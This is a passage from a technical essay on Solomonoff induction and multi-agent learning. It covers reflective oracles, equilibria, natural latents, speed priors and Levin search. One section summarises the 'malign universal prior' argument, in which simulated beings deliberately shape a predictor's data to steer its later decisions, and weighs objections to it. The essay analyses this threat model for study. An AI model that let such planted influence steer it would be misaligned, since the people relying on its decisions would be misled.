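Matching pennies shows how the oracle resolves a game between equally powerful agents. The first player gets 1 point if the two choices match, and the second gets 1 point if they differ.

Suppose the players know each other's policies and care only about the current round. Let the first play heads with probability $h$ and the second with probability $g$. The first player expects $g$ points from heads and $1-g$ from tails. The formula above then gives $\tfrac12[g-(1-g)+1]=g$, so the first player queries whether the second plays heads more than half the time. The same calculation for the second player gives $1-h$, so that player queries whether the first plays tails more than half the time.

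If $g$ were above one half, the first player would always play heads. The second would then always play tails, so $g$ would be zero. If $g$ were below one half, the first would always play tails and the second always heads, so $g$ would be one. Hence $g=1/2$, and the same reasoning gives $h=1/2$. The oracle therefore has to answer both queries with a fair coin toss, and the players play the game's only equilibrium. Each player only asks the oracle which action is better, and the randomness comes from the oracle's answers when the two actions are tied.

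This also explains how the new class avoids the impossibility results. Nachbar's results require a matching deterministic policy for every random one. Wyeth and colleagues give a policy that violates this condition, using a list of all programs $T_1$, $T_2$ and so on. At step $t$ the policy queries the oracle about which of two actions $T_t$ is more likely to take, and takes the other. Every deterministic policy in the class is some $T_t$, so the new policy differs from it at step $t$. A similar diagonal argument excluded agents as powerful as the learner from the ordinary hypotheses, but here it helps the new class include them.

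Foster and Young's result depends on perturbing payoffs by arbitrary real numbers. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it cannot include arbitrary real payoffs, and that the oracle can complete unfinished programs so that two actions have exactly equal values. The reply is correct, but it restricts the payoffs and does not refute the theorem. Almost all real numbers are uncomputable, so a theorem about almost all perturbations can be true even if every game with computable payoffs is an exception.

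### What the players converge to

When players know the game and each other's policies, there is an equilibrium within the class. It is also *subgame perfect*, meaning that each policy is a best response even after histories that never occur. Cases where the players have to learn are harder.

Wyeth and colleagues first take Kalai and Lehrer's setting, a repeated game with known, computable payoffs and visible moves. Each player models every opponent with a mixture over the whole class and plays a best response. With probability one, from some time on, the players play almost as in an ε-Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round approach fifty-fifty play. In 2016, Leike and colleagues claimed this kind of convergence for players who all know that the others are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues point out that the 2016 paper neither proved the claim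 nor constructed the required class of policies, and they show that the players don't need to know this about each other.

If the players don't know the game, a grain of truth isn't enough. Leike and colleagues show this with the matching pennies player who repeats heads, heads, tails forever. If the second player always plays heads, one player wins two thirds of the rounds and the other wins one third. Either could win every round by changing policy. But suppose each has a *dogmatic prior*, which gives a high probability to never getting reward again after any departure from the player's current policy. Then neither player departs, so neither sees evidence against this belief. Both priors still give positive weight to the truth, and both players correctly predict what they will see under their current policies. Meulemans and colleagues show that in any environment, any set of deterministic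 policies is an equilibrium relative to some set of beliefs that the players' experience never contradicts.

To converge in an unknown game, the players need to explore more than a Bayes-optimal agent does. Leike et al. and Wyeth et al. use *Thompson sampling*, in which the player draws one environment at random from its posterior, acts as if that environment were the true one until only a small fraction of the total discounted reward remains, and then draws again. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a fraction of 1%, this takes 44 steps. The fraction shrinks over time. A dogmatic belief stops such a player from exploring only until it draws an environment in which a different action looks good.

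If all players do this, the probability that a given player's policy is within ε of a best response approaches one. The result holds for every computable game, including those that consist of a single endless sequence of different situations. The players don't need to know at the start that anyone else exists.

| Players | What they know at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | The game and all policies | A subgame-perfect Nash equilibrium exists in the class |
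| Bayesian | A repeated game, but not the other policies | Play approaches that of an ε-Nash equilibrium |
| Bayesian | Neither the game nor the other policies | They may stay out of equilibrium forever |
| Thompson sampling | Neither the game nor the other policies | Each policy is an ε-best response with probability approaching one |

The last result compares a policy only with the best one available from the current history onwards, so a player that has fallen into a trap where no action ever yields reward still passes the test. The players also don't learn what would happen after histories they never see, so their equilibrium needn't be subgame perfect.

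The theorem also restricts the prior. Thompson sampling draws an environment, so Wyeth and colleagues assume weights that add up to one and that a program with the oracle can estimate to any precision. The universal prior's weights of $2^{-K}$ add up to less than one, and dividing them by their sum doesn't give weights that a program can approximate from below, so the theorem doesn't cover the universal prior. It covers substitutes, such as a weight of $2^{-i}$ for the $i$-th program on a list, but these don't follow description length in the same way. The result for Bayesian players in known repeated games doesn't have this gap, because the oracle can complete the mixture.

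### The reflective universal inductor

Meulemans and colleagues also use reflective oracles for their universe-learning agents, but they propose an alternative as well. They object to how a reflective oracle treats programs that never finish. Solomonoff's mixture loses the probability that such programs fail to assign, whereas a reflective oracle divides it between 0 and 1 in a way unrelated to simplicity. Unfinished programs can therefore skew the mixture's predictions arbitrarily. They acknowledge that this does little harm if the true source always produces output, because the convergence theorem and the loss bound still hold.

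Their alternative oracle answers questions only about a universal mixture $\rho$ over programs that can consult this same oracle. Given a bit $b$, a threshold $p$ and a history $h$, it reports whether $\rho(b\mid h)$ is above $p$. If the two are equal, the answer may again be random. They call $\rho$ the *reflective universal inductor* and prove that it exists. Unfinished programs contribute to $\rho$ only what they output.

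The inductor takes the reuse of a model across agents to an extreme, because a hypothesis doesn't need to contain any code for the model. It can describe ten agents that all predict with $\rho$ by giving each of them access to the oracle. The learner predicts those agents with the same $\rho$ that they use.

The construction has two limitations. First, all agents must share one prior, because the oracle is tied to a particular mixture. Reflective oracles answer questions about any program, so they allow agents with different priors to interact. Second, before writing each bit of output, a program must calculate a number $N$ without consulting the oracle, and it can then make at most $N$ queries. A program can estimate a probability to a given precision within this limit, since ten halvings of an interval locate a number to about one part in a thousand. But optimal planning over an infinite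 future needs a number of queries that can't be bounded in advance, so agents that rely on the inductor can only plan a fixed number of steps ahead.

### Why planning a few steps ahead can fail

Like Self-AIXI, such an agent relies on its self-model for everything beyond the steps it plans. It should improve as the self-model learns from its better actions. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI approaches optimal planning in this way if its mixture meets an extra condition.

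The condition concerns the value that the agent expects to lose by following its self-model instead of the optimal policy. The expected loss after an arbitrary action must be less than $1/\gamma$ times the expected loss after an action the self-model predicts, or about 1.11 times for a discount factor of 0.9. Meulemans and colleagues show that Solomonoff mixtures can violate this condition, so the condition can't rule out their counterexample to fixed-step planning.

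A hypothetical example shows how an agent can get stuck. Each day, the agent can either take 1 point or enter a corridor, where turning left earns 10 points and turning right earns none. Suppose the agent's self-model gives a left turn a probability of only 5%. A one-step planner then values the corridor at 0.5 points and takes the 1 point instead. If it were in the corridor, it would see the 10 points one step ahead and turn left. But it never enters, so its self-model never gets the evidence that would correct the 5% estimate. Planning two steps ahead solves this case, but the same problem arises for a two-step planner if the corridor has two turns, and for any fixed number of planning steps if the corridor has enough turns.

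This can happen even when the true hypothesis is among those considered from the start. As long as the agent stays out of the corridor, a universe in which it would turn left and one in which it would turn right give the same predictions, so experience never changes their relative weights. The problem resembles a dogmatic prior, except that the false belief is about the agent's own future behaviour.

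Meulemans and colleagues also describe a way around the problem. Agents with a grain of truth converge to nearly best responses to their own beliefs if the number of planning steps grows without limit and the errors in their value estimates shrink to zero. Their beliefs also come to match what they observe. This equilibrium can differ from a Nash equilibrium, because an agent with a coupled prior may treat its own action as evidence about similar agents. The agents' beliefs about courses of action they never try can also remain wrong.

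### Many oracles, one shared choice

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of learning agents, has objected that many reflective oracles exist and that all the agents must use the same one.

Different oracles can lead to different behaviour. Suppose two drivers meet every day on a narrow road, and each gets a point if both keep to the same side. Each asks the oracle whether the other keeps left with probability above one half. The oracle can consistently answer yes to both, answer no to both, or answer each with a fair coin toss. Some oracles will therefore lead both drivers to keep left, and others will lead both to keep right. If the drivers use different oracles, one may keep left and the other right, with each choosing the side that would be best if its own oracle's answers described the other driver. A shared oracle therefore lets the agents reason about each other and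 also determines which equilibrium they play.

Learning may help, because "always keep right" is a computable policy and so belongs to the class of every reflective oracle. Each driver would soon predict which side the other takes. But both might then switch at once, and the convergence theorems don't determine the outcome, because they assume a single oracle.

Oracles also differ in more than the choice of equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues note that when a program never halts, an oracle can complete it in any way. As a result, every probability measure, even an uncomputable one, belongs to the class of some reflective oracle, and some reflective oracles are not limit-computable. All the classes contain the computable measures, but whether they share any others is an open question. An agent that consults one oracle may therefore lie outside the hypotheses of an agent that consults another,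 in which case the second agent again lacks a grain of truth.

Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that all players use the same oracle. They think the assumption is more reasonable when a single agent models both itself and its environment, since the agent can use one oracle for both. The learner's predictions converge even if the environment doesn't consult an oracle, as long as the environment belongs to the learner's class, which includes every computable environment. More speculatively, they suggest that members of a common culture, or parts of a single mind, might share something like an oracle.

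The later work removes some other restrictions. Wyeth and colleagues extend the oracles to players with different sets of actions, who now need only one shared oracle. The reflective universal inductor removes the arbitrary completion of unfinished programs, one source of differences between oracles. But Meulemans and colleagues don't know whether a given prior determines a unique inductor, and their agents have to share the prior as well as the oracle. Kosoy's objection therefore still applies to separately built agents, which have no evident way to settle on the same oracle before they meet.

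## What the predictions leave undetermined about the agents

A learner can predict every agent around it correctly without determining which agents exist, where one ends and another begins, or what each of them wants. The argument has two premises. All the guarantees about Solomonoff induction concern its predictions, and programs that divide the world into agents differently can make the same predictions. If both premises are true, the guarantees give no reason to prefer one division over another.

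### Same predictions, different agents

Dominance, the loss bounds and the convergence theorem are statements about the probabilities of strings, so replacing a program with a differently built one that gives the same probabilities does not affect these results.

For the second premise, suppose a camera films two carts that move boxes around a warehouse. A *one-planner* program for the film has a single planner that chooses both carts' moves. A *two-planner* program has a planner for each cart, and each planner works out the best joint plan and carries out its own half. If the two planners break ties in the same way, both programs give the same probability to every possible film, even though the first contains one agent with two bodies and the second contains two agents who cooperate.

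An experiment can help decide between one planner for both carts and a planner in each, but it can't rule out every division except one. If someone cuts the radio link between the carts, a cart that depends on a central computer will stop, while a cart with its own planner will keep going. Two programs that predict different results are different hypotheses, and the result will favour one of them. But if both carts keep going, a one-planner program can still fit the film by adding a backup link that nobody noticed, though this takes more bits.

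### Do the shortest programs decide?

Perhaps we can use the lengths of the programs to determine how many agents there are, which the predictions leave open. If the shortest programs have most of the weight, we could inspect them and count the agents.

Suppose the one-planner program takes 1,000 bits and the two-planner program takes 1,003. The one-planner program then has eight times the weight. Both programs give the same probability to every observation, so no evidence can change this ratio. In most uses of Solomonoff induction, evidence eventually outweighs a difference as small as three bits.

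The shortest program may also have only a small part of the weight. If one program of 1,000 bits contains a single planner and 1,024 programs of 1,005 bits each contain two, the two-planner programs together have 32 times the weight of the single-planner program. Sterkenburg notes that the weight of a sequence's shortest description doesn't match the sequence's probability under $M$, even up to a constant factor. So the shortest description's share of the weight can be arbitrarily small, depending on the sequence.

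The predictions also don't determine the programs' weights. Sterkenburg describes a theorem that gives many ways to write the same universal predictor. We get exactly the same $M$ by feeding fair coin flips to one machine or biased flips to a suitable different machine. With biased flips, a shorter program isn't necessarily more probable. So someone who knew every prediction of $M$ couldn't work out how much weight belongs to programs with two planners.

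### What each agent wants

The same problem arises for goals, even after we have agreed on who the agents are. Suppose one player in the ten-player game always heads for red prizes. One program can score each red prize +1 and choose the moves with the highest total. Another can score each red prize −1 and choose the moves with the lowest. Both programs produce the same moves, and their lengths differ by a few bits at most.

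Mistakes create a more realistic ambiguity. Suppose that on each board the player has a nine in ten chance of going for red and otherwise wanders about. The player may always want red but sometimes lose concentration, or may always concentrate but sometimes not care about red. Both accounts give the same probabilities for the player's moves, but only under the first would a helper be doing the player a favour by handing over a red prize on a board where the player wanders.

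A preference for simplicity doesn't resolve this, as *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows. To infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, we have to assume something about how it acts on those goals, such as that it usually takes the best action available.

### What the choice of reference machine changes

By the *invariance theorem*, changing the reference machine shifts complexities by at most the length of an interpreter. But an interpreter can easily be longer than the three bits that separate our warehouse programs. Suppose another machine, $V$, has a built-in instruction to run a routine once for every moving object. On $V$, the two-planner program might take 990 bits while the one-planner program still takes 1,000. The odds would then change from 8 to 1 in favor of one planner to 1,024 to 1 in favor of two.

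A change of machine is less likely to reverse the order of two programs when their lengths differ greatly. If the interpreter in each direction is 500 bits long, the order can reverse only when the lengths differ by at most 1,000 bits. This assumes that a program run through an interpreter counts as having the same agents as the original. In the ten-player game, the program with one shared planner was 8,800 bits shorter than the program with ten separate planners, so it would be shorter on both machines.

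Evidence can make up for an unlucky choice of machine when two programs make different predictions, which is how the player models came to outweigh the shorter move statistics. If two programs make the same predictions, the ratio of their weights never changes.

Sterkenburg points out that the theorem's reassurance depends on whether we fix the machines or the sequence first. If we choose two machines and then let the sequence grow, the two complexities per symbol converge, but if we fix the sequence first, we can choose machines that make the difference as large as we like. For any two universal predictors of Solomonoff's kind, there are also sequences on which their predictions never converge.

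We could allow only simple machines, such as ones resembling ordinary programming languages, which can interpret each other with fairly short programs. But those programs would still be longer than three bits. We would also need a way to say which machines are simple without first choosing one.

In a March 2026 preprint, Sterkenburg also questions whether a universal predictor exists. The philosopher Hilary Putnam's 1963 diagonal argument against computable predictors has a counterpart for $M$'s predictions. If a program could approximate them from below, it could write ones until the predicted probability of another one rose above one half, then write a zero, and repeat this forever. The resulting sequence would be computable, but $M$ would never learn it. Since $M$ learns every computable sequence, no such program exists. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method,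 and that every method we can run needs restrictive assumptions.

One can accept Solomonoff's predictor as an uncomputable ideal and still reject that conclusion. Sterkenburg's argument about simplicity is harder to avoid. The predictor is reliable because of dominance, a property that every universal mixture has, whichever machine it uses. So the predictor's success is not evidence that its machine divides the world correctly.

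### Two inductors in a bar

If the theory doesn't fix a division, two learners could predict equally well and still divide the world differently. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask in *Natural Latents* when this can't happen. In one of their puzzles, two Solomonoff inductors are a customer and a bartender. The customer points at another patron's unfamiliar drink and asks for one. The bartender points at a picture on the menu to check, the customer agrees, and the drink that arrives is what the customer expected.

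This is surprising because a single example fits a huge number of categories. The customer might sort drinks by colour and the bartender by alcohol content. If the customer asked for a blue drink, the bartender would hear a request for 10% alcohol and might serve a pink one. The two can't exchange enough examples to rule out every such misunderstanding. Their success at prediction doesn't rule them out either, because their programs may use different internal variables.

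Wentworth and Lorell study a version with probabilities instead of programs. Alice and Bob agree on the joint probabilities of two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but each explains them with a different hidden variable, called a *latent*. Each latent must satisfy *mediation*, which means that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once we know its value. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure of being able to calculate her latent from Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers also satisfies *redundancy*, which means that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are each enough to determine it. A latent that satisfies both conditions is a *natural latent*.

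To see why redundancy is enough, suppose that Bob's latent left some doubt about Alice's. Since $X_1$ and $X_2$ each determine Alice's latent, learning $X_1$ would then give us new information about $X_2$. But Bob's latent makes them independent by assumption, so there can be no such doubt. Redundancy is also necessary. Bob could use $X_1$ as his latent, because $X_1$ and $X_2$ are trivially independent once we know $X_1$. Alice could then calculate her latent from Bob's only if $X_1$ determines it. The same argument applies to $X_2$.

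The temperature of a gas is roughly a natural latent for two distant parts of its container. We can determine the temperature from either part, and once we know it, the detailed motions in one part give us almost no information about the other.

They also give a version for description lengths, which applies to the bar. Each drink is a string $x_i$, and the inductors look for a string $\Lambda$ that contains what the drinks have in common. Mediation requires that $\Lambda$ and a separate remainder for each drink together be about as short as any joint description of this form. Redundancy requires that, for each drink, $\Lambda$ plus a suitable remainder be about as short as any description of that drink alone. If the customer and the bartender each find a string that meets both conditions, a short program can turn either string into the other.

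When there are several kinds of drink, the inductors also have to sort the drinks into groups. Suppose there are eight drinks. Drinks 1, 2, 5 and 7 share information, as do 3 and 4, and 6 and 8, but the three groups share none with one another. Only one sorting puts related drinks together and keeps unrelated drinks apart. The bartender makes a new drink by combining a group's common string with fresh details, and the customer's version of that string describes the drink just as well.

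### Where the agreement can fail

A natural latent may not exist. The random point and the random line through it, from the earlier discussion of mutual information, share $n$ bits, but no string that follows from each of them alone contains those bits. Two learners modeling a pair of agents related in this way are not guaranteed to find the same hidden variable.

Noise can also prevent redundancy. When players take the best move only six times in ten, one player's record doesn't justify a 1,000-bit planner, so it can't be expected to reveal one. Wentworth and Lorell suggest grouping observations in such cases. Using the planner to predict five of these players saves 1,975 bits compared with guessing, and a shared planner with settings for all five takes about 1,350 bits, so each half of the group might reveal the planner even though no single player does.

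The more serious limitation for our question is that the theorem assumes Alice and Bob already agree on how to split the data into $X_1$ and $X_2$. In the bar, both inductors start with the same list of individual drinks. That is a reasonable simplification, but the list of agents is part of what we wanted to find out. Two learners who agree that a record contains ten players may be able to agree on what kind of player each one is, but they can't use the theorem to determine whether the warehouse contains one agent or two.

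The sorting rule also has trouble with agents. It would put all ten players in one group because they share a planner, even though they want different colours. To separate them by colour, both learners would have to treat the planner as background knowledge and look only at what remains.

### What has been proved since

Real categories satisfy the conditions only approximately, so much of the later work concerns errors. One question is whether a latent that involves some randomness of its own can always be replaced by one that we can calculate from the observations. Two learners with the same data could both work out the second kind exactly. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof in August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen report in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that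 they spent about 20 hours working through the proof and found a fatal flaw.

A year later, Lorell (2026), in *Redux*, gave a new proof, which he developed with the help of language models and checked with the proof-verification software Lean. For any latent $V$ of two observations $X$ and $Y$, there is a function $\Gamma$ of the observations such that

$$I(X;Y\mid\Gamma)+H(\Gamma\mid X)+H(\Gamma\mid Y)\;\le\; C\,\big[I(X;Y\mid V)+I(V;X\mid Y)+I(V;Y\mid X)\big].$$

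Here $H$ measures remaining uncertainty and $I$ measures shared information, both in bits. The first term on each side is the error in mediation, and the other two are errors in redundancy. Lorell's proof gives $C=1771$. In the comments, others reported proofs that lower $C$ to 698 and then 96, a proof that $C$ can't be below 1.948, and an extension to more than two observations.

If the original latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, $C = 96$ guarantees only that the new latent's error is at most 0.96 bits, which is almost the one bit needed to answer a yes-or-no question. A value of $C$ near 2 would make the guarantee useful.

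Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* allows many latents, each of which contributes to a particular set of observations. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* illustrates it with 36 points in four clusters, which form two pairs. Some latents describe a single cluster, others describe a pair, and another describes the shape all the clusters share. For each set of observations, the theory compares the total information in the latents that contribute to it with the information in the observations. If two models achieve the minimum for every set, each latent in one model is a function of the corresponding latent in the other, together with the latents that contribute to larger sets. Agreement on a natural latent is the special case with a single shared latent.

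This suits agents better, because people belong to teams and have habits, and a model may need levels for teams, people and habits. However, two models' levels needn't match one to one when the fit is imperfect. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat considers a random walk that two models divide into intervals at different points. Each latent in one model then depends on a few latents in the other and has no exact counterpart. Similarly, if two learners watch a crowd, one learner's "group" could correspond to parts of several of the other's groups. Condensation also starts from observations that both learners have already agreed on, so it still relies on an assumption about how to split the data.

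### Models from nobody's point of view

The customer and the bartender see the bar from opposite sides of the counter, so they receive different data. We can hope that each finds a program with two parts, a description of the bar that doesn't depend on the viewer and a pointer to the viewer's position. They could then compare their descriptions of the bar. But Solomonoff induction only has to predict one learner's observations, and its shortest program may mix the two parts.

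People may use third-person models because they have to communicate, which a solitary predictor doesn't. "The glass to the left of the till" is more useful to a listener than a description of the speaker's visual field. The universal prior doesn't give a program extra weight for having contents that are easy to communicate. Third-person models might still be shorter, since one set of physical laws can account for many views of the same room. A learner whose data include conversation has another reason to find them, because they help predict what other people will say. Neither consideration guarantees that two learners will find the same third-person model.

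### Agents who produce the data on purpose

Some programs that fit the data contain agents of a very different kind. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that the universal prior may give substantial weight to programs in which intelligent beings deliberately produce the observer's data. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* sets out the argument in detail. A short program can describe a simple universe that runs long enough to produce a civilisation. Its members might realise that someone elsewhere is making important decisions with the universal prior. They could then write the data this person has seen so far into some easily located part of their universe, and change the continuation when it suits them. An ordinary physical hypothesis needs bits to specify which data stream to output. The civilisation chooses an important stream itself, so its program may need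 fewer bits for this. Both programs predict the same observations until the continuation changes, so no evidence before then can distinguish them.

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises the main objection, which is that the universal prior is uncomputable. Beings inside a computable program can't run it or simulate anyone who does, so it is unclear how they could find out which data to produce. One reply to that post is that they need only understand the prior well enough to influence it, and that a problem often has a much easier solution than the obvious one. That makes the scenario possible, but its weight depends on the lengths of programs that nobody has written. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* describes a different doubt, which its author has partly given up: if the prior really does favour such beings, then taking them seriously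 is correct reasoning and not a vulnerability. This defence assumes that the prior's weights are a good guide to what exists, but for programs that agree on all the data so far, those weights depend partly on the reference machine.

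## What changes when computation is limited

Solomonoff induction runs every program for as long as it takes, without having to search for a good one, and has unlimited memory for complete programs that model everything the learner observes. A learner on a real computer has limited time and memory for finding models of other agents, running them, and modelling everything else it observes.

### The cost of running a model

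In 2002 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *speed prior*, which penalises slow programs as well as long ones. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that, up to a constant factor, it gives a string $x$ the first of these two values, and they propose the second as a variant:

$$\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-2\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)},\qquad\qquad \sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}.$$

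Each sum runs over the programs $p$ that print $x$, where $\ell(p)$ is the program's length and $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps it takes. Without the $t$, the second sum would be the universal prior. In the variant, doubling the running time halves a program's weight, as does adding one bit of code. In Schmidhuber's version, length counts twice, so one extra bit reduces the weight as much as a fourfold increase in running time.

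We apply the variant to the ten players by adding the logarithm of each player's running time to its earlier total for 10,000 moves. Suppose the planner examines every line of play 20 moves ahead. With four choices per move, there are $4^{20}=2^{40}$ lines for each predicted move, or about $2^{53}$ for the whole record. We invented the other running times.

| | Code plus surprise (bits) | Logarithm of steps | Total |
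|---|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing | 20,000 | 15 | 20,015 |
| Move statistics | 12,500 | 20 | 12,520 |
| Player models | 8,300 | 53 | 8,353 |
| Physical simulation | 51,000 | 400 | 51,400 |

Limiting computation doesn't change the order. The player models are billions of times slower than the statistics, but the penalty for this is only 33 bits, so they catch up about 55 moves later than under the universal prior. Even a planner that looked 1,000 moves ahead, which no computer could run, would overtake the statistics after about 6,300 moves instead of 3,000.

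The speed prior penalizes additional agents just as lightly. Running one planner for ten players takes ten times as long as running it for one, which adds a penalty of 3.3 bits. If the 10,000 moves involve only 100 different situations, a program that stores the planner's answers is about 100 times faster, but this reduces the penalty by less than seven bits, and the code for storing them may well be longer than that.

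The speed prior's penalty becomes severe when a program's running time grows exponentially with the size of the system it simulates. The best general methods we know for simulating quantum mechanics on an ordinary computer take exponential time, so an exact simulation of a room full of particles would be penalized by a huge number of bits. Many people think this makes the speed prior a worse guide to what to believe, because the difficulty of simulating a physical law is not obviously evidence that the law is false.

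Filan and colleagues prove that the variant still learns a large class of sources, those whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length. If such a source is deterministic, the variant makes at most on the order of $\log n$ errors in $n$ predictions. If it involves chance, the expected extra loss is at most on the order of $\sqrt{n\log n}$. For Schmidhuber's version, they prove only the logarithmic bound for deterministic sources, and the question is open for sources that involve chance. The ten players all make random mistakes, so the logarithmic bound doesn't cover them.

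Neither speed prior is practical to compute. The original takes exponential time in general and the variant takes doubly exponential time, according to Filan and colleagues, who also prove that neither can be computed in polynomial time. The learner's guarantee therefore doesn't cover an opponent who predicts with the same speed prior, because that opponent is too slow. So the difficulty with equally powerful agents returns, even though everything is now computable.

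A real learner usually has a deadline, which is much harsher than a logarithmic penalty. If it has time for $2^{30}$ steps before each move, a planner that looks 15 moves ahead finishes just in time, and one that looks 20 moves ahead takes a thousand times too long. The slower planner is useless, however short its code or accurate its predictions. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* argues that an animal may do better to memorise roughly how fast a feather falls than to work it out from physical laws, because the exact answer would come too late. Similarly, a learner under time pressure may use a table of an opponent's habits even when it has enough data to justify a model of the opponent's goals.

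Deadlines matter more when agents model each other. Suppose each of ten card players predicts the other nine by simulating them, and each simulated player does the same. Three levels of this take $9^3=729$ simulations for one prediction. The speed prior would penalize this computation by less than ten bits, but a player with one second to move would have to stop simulating after the first or second level and use a cruder method for the deeper levels.

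### The cost of finding a model

*Levin search*, named after the mathematician Leonid Levin, looks for a good program by trying all programs at once and giving more time to shorter ones. In phase $i$ it runs every program $p$ of at most $i$ bits for $2^{i-\ell(p)}$ steps, then moves on to phase $i+1$. It stops when some program's output passes a test. If a program of length $\ell$ passes after $T$ steps, the search finds it within about

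$$2^{\ell}\,T=\frac{T}{P},\qquad P=2^{-\ell},$$

steps, up to a constant factor. For example, a 10-bit program that needs 1,024 steps succeeds in phase 20, by which time the search has used at most about two million steps.

Ray Solomonoff called $T/P$ the *conceptual jump size* of a problem. Grace Solomonoff reports in *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size* that he used this ratio as a rough estimate before he met Levin, whose search procedure could achieve it. Ray Solomonoff later showed that the procedure is close to the best possible for a blind search.

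In the earlier example, finding the tenth player's model without the stored planning core means searching for 1,050 bits, which takes $2^{1050}$ times as long as running the right model. If the core can be called by name, the search only has to find the 50 bits of settings and the 20-bit call, so the factor drops to $2^{70}$. The core that reduced the loss by 980 bits in the ideal theory therefore divides the search time by $2^{980}$, or about $10^{295}$.

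Even searching $2^{70}$ candidates would take about 37,000 years on a computer that tests a billion per second. If the core comes up so often that calling it takes only 2 bits, the factor is $2^{52}$ and the search takes about 52 days. The search is much faster if the learner can find the settings in two parts. Suppose 25 bits describe the player's favourite colours and 25 describe its carelessness, and the right colours improve the predictions noticeably even with the wrong carelessness. Then the learner can search for each part separately, testing about $2^{27}$ candidates each time, and both searches together take well under a second.

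The 1,000-bit core is far beyond any blind search, so the learner has to build it up from smaller discoveries. Ray Solomonoff suggested *training sequences*, in which a teacher arranges problems so that each one needs only a small jump from what the learner already knows. A learner without a teacher could run short searches on every piece of data and keep whatever works. But someone must first cut the data into pieces, and Grace Solomonoff reports from notes by Alex Solomonoff that there are a huge number of ways to do this. With the ten players, the obvious pieces are the individual players' records, but a learner can't divide the data that way if it hasn't noticed when one player leaves and another sits down.

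Levin search also needs a test for success, which is easy to provide when the task is to reproduce a given string. But a model of an agent can match all the agent's moves so far and still fail on the next board, so the learner still needs something like a simplicity prior to judge whether to trust a model that the search finds.

### Past data as a saving of time

*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* connects search time to what earlier problems have in common with the new one. Let $h$ be a solution, $D$ the past data and $\ell(h\mid D)$ the code length of $h$ for a system that has learned from $D$. Then

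$$\log_2\frac{\text{search time without } D}{\text{search time with } D}=\ell(h)-\ell(h\mid D).$$

With the best possible compression, the right side becomes the algorithmic mutual information between the solution and the data. For the tenth player, this is about 980 bits, which is nearly all of the planning core.

The formula follows almost directly from the definition of search time as running time divided by probability. It assumes that the solution runs equally fast either way, and it leaves out the time needed to extract the core from the data, though extraction may be the hardest part. The theory also covers only tasks where a checker can recognise a correct answer, as *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* acknowledges.

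Still, the result explains why a bounded learner should store a shared model. With unlimited time and a reliable checker, a system can solve every solvable task by brute force and does not need to learn from past tasks. Stored knowledge is worth having only when time is penalized. The paper warns that systems with very large amounts of compute could therefore become "savants", which get everything right by exhaustive search without learning reusable structure.

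One way to store knowledge is to give short names to pieces of code that recur. DreamCoder, a system that Kevin Ellis and colleagues developed around 2020, does this explicitly. It searches for programs that solve a set of tasks, rewrites them to expose common parts, and adds a part to its library if this reduces the combined length of the library and the solutions. It also trains a neural network to predict which library routines a new task will need. The rule for adding a part is a practical version of the break-even calculation for the shared planning core, except that DreamCoder can compare only the rewritings it finds.

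A larger library can slow the search for a program, because each new routine makes the other choices slightly less probable. If a program consists of 30 choices from a list of 16 routines, adding a seventeenth that the program doesn't use makes the program 2.6 bits longer and about six times slower to find. A learner that has stored a planner will recognise the next planner sooner, but take a little longer to recognise a player who simply follows the walls.

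### Knowing one agent and not the rest

We often know one person well and almost nothing about the strangers around them, but a hypothesis in Solomonoff induction has to cover the strangers too.

Suppose a learner watches a player and a busy street at the same time, and has only two programs for predicting them. Program A has an excellent model of the player and a poor one of the street, so during each move it loses 0.6 bits on the player and 5 on the street. Program B guesses the player's moves blindly but has a better model of the street, so it loses 2 bits on the player and 3 on the street. B loses 0.6 fewer bits per move in total, so after 100 moves A's weight relative to B's has fallen by a factor of about $2^{60}$. The learner now guesses the player's moves almost blindly, because A lost its weight by predicting the traffic poorly.

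The ideal learner has a third program that combines the good halves of both and loses only 3.6 bits per move. A bounded learner may not have found this program or may be unable to run it. The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of agents: five candidate models for each of ten agents make almost ten million complete programs.

For prediction there is a neat way around this. We can allow hypotheses that predict only at certain times and are silent otherwise, which learning theorists call *specialists*. At each step the learner averages the specialists that are active and adjusts only their weights, keeping the total weight of the active group the same. If specialist $s$ starts with weight $w_s$, then

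$$\text{loss of the learner while } s \text{ is active}\;\le\;\text{loss of } s+\log_2\frac{1}{w_s}.$$

To see why, suppose $s$ copies the learner's prediction whenever it would otherwise be silent. This doesn't change the average, and it makes $s$ a complete hypothesis, so the usual dominance argument applies. At the steps where $s$ copies the learner, their losses are equal and cancel. If a specialist in the seventh player has a weight of $2^{-1070}$, the learner therefore loses at most 1,070 more bits than the specialist on that player's moves, however badly the learner predicts the street.

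Choosing actions is harder than predicting, because the value of an action can depend on parts of the world that no hypothesis describes. Vanessa Kosoy discusses this problem in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). A learner can usually work only with hypotheses that it can feasibly simulate, so it can't assume that the true environment is one of them. Learning theory has good tools for prediction in this situation, but far fewer for choosing actions. Other agents add to the difficulty, partly because of the grain of truth problem and partly because they can remember the learner's mistakes. Those mistakes may then be permanent, while most guarantees for learners that act assume that every mistake can be undone.

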